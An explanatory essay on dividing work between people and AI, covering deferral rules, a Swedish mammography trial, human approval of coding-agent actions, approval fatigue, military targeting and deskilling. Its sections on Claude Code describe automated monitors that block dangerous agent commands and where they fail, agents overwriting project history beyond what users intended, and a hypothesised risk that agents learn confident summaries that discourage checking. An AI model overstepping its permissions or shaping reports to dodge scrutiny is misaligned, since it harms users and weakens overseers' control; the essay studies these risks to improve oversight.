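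*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares how accurately people and an AI, working separately, checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

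Anyone who assumed people would be right on 80.6% of the referred sentences would have expected a gain of 2.9 percentage points, almost twice the actual gain.

Referral can also make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) describes an environmental case study in which a rule referred 44% of cases to reviewers, although the model was right on 93% of the referred cases. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The rule referred so many cases because it treated a missed detection as a very serious error. This priority can justify some loss of accuracy, but only if the reviewers catch what the model misses.

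An organisation has to track what its reviewers do to find out how good they are. Lonkar suggests counting how often a reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes a correct answer, or passes an unclear case to someone else.

### Learning a deferral rule from data

Learning to defer means training a model together with the rule that decides which cases go to people. David Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, using records of people's decisions, so that the model could concentrate on the cases left to it. A developer can instead train the model first and add a confidence cut-off afterwards, but the model then spends part of its training on cases that people will handle anyway.

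Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a simple way to do it in 2020. They treated "ask the person" as one more answer the model can give. For each past case, training tries to minimise

−log *p*(correct answer) − *r* log *p*(ask the person)

where *r* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. The second term rewards the model for choosing "ask the person" on the kinds of case that people get right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the resulting rule refers a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

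The method needs past cases for which the organisation knows both what the person decided and the right answer. It also assumes that people will keep performing as they did in those cases, but people can improve with practice, and they may behave differently once they know that the AI found a case difficult.

### Automating a case or showing the AI's estimate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) account for how information about the AI's view affects people. For each case, they ask whether the AI should decide alone and, if not, what information it should give the person. Two of them also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.

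One method for dividing decisions is based on a single curve, *V*(*x*), the share of cases people get right when the AI shows them a probability *x* of "true". If its probabilities are accurate, the AI alone would be right in a share max(*x*, 1 − *x*) of these cases. Under this method, the organisation should automate the cases where that share is higher than *V*(*x*).

To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based database. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to accept its answer. The best rule was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

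The researchers used the curve to predict how well other arrangements would work, then tested them on new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Tested accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who always see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
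| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements was therefore more accurate than either the AI alone or people who had its advice on every statement, and it took less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the referred statements made no clear difference, since a probability near 50% gives them little information.

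People made mistakes on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

The test also showed why a rule should allow for what people are told. In another arrangement, participants saw only one of three probabilities, in effect "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true". Earlier methods, which use people's unaided accuracy, would have predicted 61% accuracy on the "likely false" group. Actual accuracy was 73%, the same as the prediction from the curve.

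These participants were members of the public checking facts that anyone could look up, so they had little of the private information a nurse or merchant might have. The AI was also a 2024 model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

The AI may still help with a referred case by providing evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Adding the AI's conclusion and confidence led people to rely on it too much. But the evidence stopped helping as participants became more practised.

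### How much review a system needs

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, because one model's confidence may be a better guide to when it is wrong. For example, two models might each get 20 of 100 cases wrong, and people might review the 20 cases in which each model is least confident and get 18 of them right. If those 20 cases include 15 of the model's errors, 5 errors remain among the other 80, and the final total is 93 right. If the model's confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, the 20 cases include about 4 errors, about 16 remain among the other 80, and the total is about 82.

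*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, found such a difference between real systems. The researchers gave 16 AI agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each agent, and the other half to check that the agent and its reviewers would together reach at least 76% accuracy, with 95% statistical confidence.

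On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Reaching the target required sending 39.2% of cases to people with GPT-5.4, but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong.

No clinician reviewed any cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of referred cases right, but warned that these cases may be harder than average. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed them to be right 81% of the time.

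Comparing review rates at a single target can also mislead. Some agents use only a few confidence levels, so moving the cut-off by one step can send many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at signalling its errors. But it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable cut-off far exceeded the target.

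*The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that firms should care less about a tool's accuracy than about how much of its output a person must still inspect. It also shows why firms need to measure that amount separately for each task. One model was right 92.7% of the time across a set of financial workflows, but only 31.9% of the time at reconciliation, or checking whether two sets of records match.

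### Setting the cut-off from expert evaluations

A confidence cut-off is safe only if the answers above it are good enough. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, November 2026) presents a way to establish this from a limited number of expert evaluations. In the systems it considers, one model answers a question and a second scores the answer and suggests corrections. If the score is high enough, the organisation releases the answer. Otherwise the first model tries again, and after a fixed number of attempts the question goes to a person.

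1. The organisation lists some possible rules, each with a cut-off for the score and a limit on attempts.
2. It runs the system on trial questions, and experts mark the answers that pass as right or wrong.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the maximum it will tolerate. It approves the rule only if this is very unlikely.
4. It adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, people handle everything.

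Suppose experts check 100 answers and find one error. If the true error rate were 5%, they would find one error or none only about 3.7% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But an organisation that tests 30 rules will probably find at least one that looks this good by luck, so it needs stronger evidence for each.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with a maximum error rate of 5%. The system could release an average of 2.50% of answers without review after 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% after 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

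In 30 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations, the method approved a rule three times, and people handled everything in the other 27. With 5,000 evaluations, it approved the same rule 29 times. The AI had not improved and the rule always released 25% of answers, so the additional evaluations only provided the evidence needed to justify using the rule.

Trusting the second model's scores instead worked badly. A rule that released an answer after three consecutive scores of at least 0.90 automated 87% of questions, but 8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

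Approving a system takes far more evaluations when it only just meets the standard. In Cho and Sun's simulations, approving a suitable rule took 600 evaluations when its error rate was 5 percentage points below the maximum, and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. They used a corrected answer key in place of working experts, whose evaluations would be noisier.

### Who should judge first

Under all these rules, the AI sorts the cases and people take the hard ones, so human knowledge is used only where the AI is uncertain. A sepsis model whose records omit a patient's dialysis catheter may still assign complete confidence to its prediction, so it would never refer the patient to the nurse who could see the catheter. An organisation can look for such errors by also sending people a small random sample of the cases the AI would have decided alone.

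The record from this arrangement can include the AI's confidence, the cut-off in force, and who made the decision. It can't show what a person would have decided in the automated cases, except for those in the random sample. Chatrath and colleagues would also record the exact version of the model and of the test it passed, because a new model may need a different cut-off.

When a person judges first and the AI second, the organisation benefits from the person's knowledge in every case, but it also has to pay someone to judge every case. The record contains the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, so the organisation can later check whether people were right to change their minds. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on the AI.

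The first answer can also be a list of possibilities. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert proposes a set of answers, and an AI removes unlikely ones and adds others the expert may have missed. For example, a physician might list pneumonia, heart failure and asthma. The AI estimates their probabilities at 50%, 15% and 1%, and also estimates a 30% probability of a blood clot in the lung, which the physician didn't list. If the rule keeps listed diagnoses above 5% and adds unlisted ones above 20%, the final list is pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.

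The system sets a lower bar for keeping a diagnosis the physician listed than for adding one the physician left out, because the physician may have had a good reason to list it. It sets both bars from past cases, for example so that it deletes no more than 5% of the correct diagnoses physicians list and adds at least 70% of those they miss. Someone still has to choose from the final list. Noorani and colleagues prove that such limits hold on average for new cases that resemble the past ones. They also offer a version that adjusts the bars as results come in, since physicians may write different lists once they are used to the AI.

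In a third arrangement, the person and the AI judge every case independently, and a second person settles their disagreements. Suppose the person and the AI each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the second person gets 10% of the disagreements wrong. If the errors are independent, the first two are both wrong in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%, so the final error rate is 1% + 1.8% = 2.8%. If the AI also makes half of the person's errors, both are wrong in 5% of cases, which nobody reviews, and they disagree in 10%, so the final error rate is 5% + 1% = 6%.

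This arrangement also uses the person's knowledge in every case, but someone examines the reasons only when the two answers differ. It produces two separate judgements of every case, so it is the best of the three for measuring how often the person and the AI disagree.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Many European breast-screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or an arrangement in which AI sorted the mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) gives the final results.

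AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post.

If a tenth of mammograms score 10 and are read twice, while the rest are read once, every 100 need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's actual reduction was 44% and that radiologists found 29% more cancers. ecancer adds that the false-positive rate did not increase.

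Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse.

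Chance could easily explain the 12% drop in interval cancers that several headlines credited to AI. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. The 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers reported in Hall (2026), *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, calls for the same caution because it is based on even fewer cases. The large saving in radiologists' time is much more certain.

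Under this arrangement, a radiologist reads every mammogram, and only the women most likely to have cancer get a second reading. A programme that keeps each AI score, each radiologist's reading and any later diagnosis can check whether women with low scores have more cancers than expected. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the images. It also doesn't show whether AI could safely clear the lowest-risk mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every one.

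## Human approval of AI actions and the loss of skill

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever score the AI gave it. Other AI systems take actions themselves, such as sending payments, changing files and running commands, and organisations often have a person approve each action before it happens. Approval makes these systems safer only if the person would notice a harmful action and refuse it.

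### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

A nurse who must approve each dose from the sepsis pump needs five things to stop a harmful one:

- time to examine the patient before the fluid starts
- evidence that could reveal the mistake, such as a view of the dialysis catheter
- the competence to understand what the evidence means
- the authority to refuse without suffering for it later
- attention at the moment the harmful dose comes up.

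Having plenty of one of the five doesn't make up for lacking another. If the nurse has each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, they have all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that detecting some errors also requires a reviewer who sees many cases. A radiologist can correct an AI's report on one patient, but a slow decline in the model's accuracy may show up only in results from thousands. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to give overseers training, authority and support, but a law can't easily keep them attentive.

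### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring. People agree with a system more often when they see its answer before forming their own, and a request for approval always puts the system's answer first.

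People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images like those from an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a safer system, because each check is less likely to find a dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who never made a mistake would need more than eight hours, on average, to find one. If software had already removed 89% of the dangerous commands, finding one of the rest would take about 76 hours.

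Software engineers call it approval fatigue when people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

### A test with dangerous commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users previously had to approve many of these commands by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these approvals with an automated check, in which a separate model reads the user's instructions and the proposed action, then blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

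Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an automated check with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

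The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person can add protection only on the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. The testers caught 6 of these, so requiring approval from both the check and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The testers would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on these commands as on the rest, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

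Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through more requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The fall is still consistent with approval fatigue.

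Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would have done them no harm. Someone protecting their own company's data might read more carefully, so the 13.6% rate may not apply to every workplace.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the check. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

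An earlier test shows that people can still contribute by clarifying what they have agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The automated check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hadn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

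Only the user knows what they meant, and the check has to infer it from a few messages. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. These percentages don't measure how well people catch errors. Most single commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

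Even so, the difference suggests that it is better to ask users to judge plans than single commands. Users reviewing a plan are well placed to say whether the agent has understood the goal and which parts of the project it should leave alone. Checking a single command is a technical task that software can often do better.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show one raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a before-and-after view of a file. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't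 made the command's effects clear; some reports involved both.

Early review also makes sense because many mistakes start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to find where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the agents' mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and the agents usually ignored it.

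But approving a plan wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. Only 37 of the 95 errors arose during task setup or planning, and some of that planning happened after work had begun. Another 34 arose while agents were carrying out actions. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. A user who approves a good plan therefore still needs a way to learn when the agent departs from it.

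Experienced users seem to be moving from approving actions (being "in the loop") to watching for trouble (being "on the loop"). According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring may be a better use of their attention if they are still watching when something goes wrong.

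### Checking a coding agent's work

People who check an agent's work can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it had a defect that the supplied test didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code.

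One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The next table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
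| Did some checking beyond the supplied test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Attempts failed most often because participants did some checking but didn't check anything relevant to the defect. Many reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like oversight in a log but tests nothing new. In five attempts, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

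Participants were usually confident even when they left the defect in place, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 attempts. Skill mattered more than confidence, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

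A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is only suggestive. The agent's work was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and people would get fewer reminders to check an agent that was wrong much less often.

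### Human control of military targeting

Time pressure can leave a person with little real control even when the rules require human approval. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock could have spent an average of 29 minutes on each target. The actual time available depends on how many people reviewed targets and how much of the work they had done before the war.

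One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

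A person can make the final decision without being able to find out whether the recommendation is right. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same files would have found no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed separate evidence, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it. An investigation would need to establish whether the officers had either.

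### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

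In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off when its own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was watching a television programme on a phone.

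Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had some real control, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber had created a job that people do badly, monitoring a car for hours when it almost always drove itself, and the accident investigators criticised the company for doing too little to address this problem.

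Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Such an arrangement may even benefit the organisation. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a nominal reviewer may leave the person affected with fewer rights. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

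Investigators would judge a reviewer's responsibility for a mistaken approval more fairly by considering what the reviewer could have done. They could give ten competent colleagues the same screen and the same 30 seconds to decide. If nine of them approved the action, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed the review.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator then has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does.

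Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine operation, because operators usually take over when something unusual has happened. But operators lose their skills when they don't use them, and they also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants could rely on what they had learned while running the plant by hand, but their successors wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

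Her argument applies to intuition because Kahneman and Klein's conditions for a trustworthy intuition include long practice with quick feedback. If the AI handles the ordinary cases, the expert gets less of that practice, and a newcomer may never get enough to develop the intuition.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that if developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage closer checking. Their position paper presents this feedback loop as a risk, not a measured effect.

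### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used this AI performed without it.

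Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

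The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so some other change at the same time may explain the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season, general trends over time and other differences between patients as remaining possible explanations.

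Workload is another possible explanation. The study includes 1,382 examinations from the later period, counting those with and without AI, which is 74% more than from the earlier period. If the same doctors were busier, they may have been more tired or hurried.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest effect. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from lower effort. Doctors used to a machine that marks suspicious areas may search less actively when it is off, but still be able to search as well as before.

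Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
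|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, the researchers detected no difference from either group's initial performance, once they adjusted for differences between patients.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Several of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

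Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may just have improved over that time. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that AI always or never erodes skill.

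Even if the Polish decline was real, patients could still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors use AI in a share *s* of examinations, and do 6 points worse in the rest, the overall change in detection is

8.1*s* − 6(1 − *s*)

This is positive when *s* is above about 43%. A hospital that uses the AI nearly all the time would therefore gain, but it would depend more on the AI working, and its doctors would be less able to notice what the AI misses.

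### Ways to keep human review effective

Regular unaided practice is the most direct answer to the problem Bainbridge described. US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Hospitals could similarly have doctors work without AI on some days, though patients examined then might lose the benefit of its help. Practising on past cases avoids that risk. But unaided work alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Comparing doctors' unaided results over time would at least reveal a decline early.

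Planted test cases can help when real errors are rare. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, then tells the screener about the test. Screeners see threats more often and get quick feedback, and the software measures how many they catch. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

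Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones, and the system must remove them before they can do harm. An organisation also needs many planted errors to judge one person. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 25, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 59% to 93%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use such tests to monitor staff for other purposes. Reviewers who fear punishment may then refuse too many actions, so the organisation should count false alarms as well as missed errors.

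Rotation and breaks can limit fatigue, but they can't fix a review that is weak from the start. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh. Replacing them every 20 requests might have kept that rate from falling to 5%, but about five in six dangerous commands would still have gotten through. A replacement also has to learn what the agent has been doing.

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions is more promising, but its success depends on what they decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people on letting users set standing rules. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

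| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model approves some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. People who reviewed each action individually approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. The experiment doesn't establish why. Yan also added some participants to the group with rules after the random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.

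People who had to approve every action did far better in this study than Anthropic's testers. The tasks were quite different, but it may have helped that the requests described each action in plain language and that more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which made paying attention worthwhile.

An automated check that sends only exceptions to a person can create similar conditions in real work. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands and 100 are dangerous. If the check flags 89 of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, the reviewer sees about 490 commands instead of 100,000, and 18% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%. The 89% and 0.4% rates come from separate Anthropic tests, so real results would differ.

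The reviewer still never sees the 11 dangerous commands that the check passes. An organisation can estimate how many dangerous commands the check misses by having people review a random sample of passed commands, as with the deferral rules described earlier, but a small sample will seldom catch a particular one in time. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both the check and the tester. Backups, spending limits and delays before permanent deletion can reduce the damage from such commands, because they work even when nobody has noticed the mistake.
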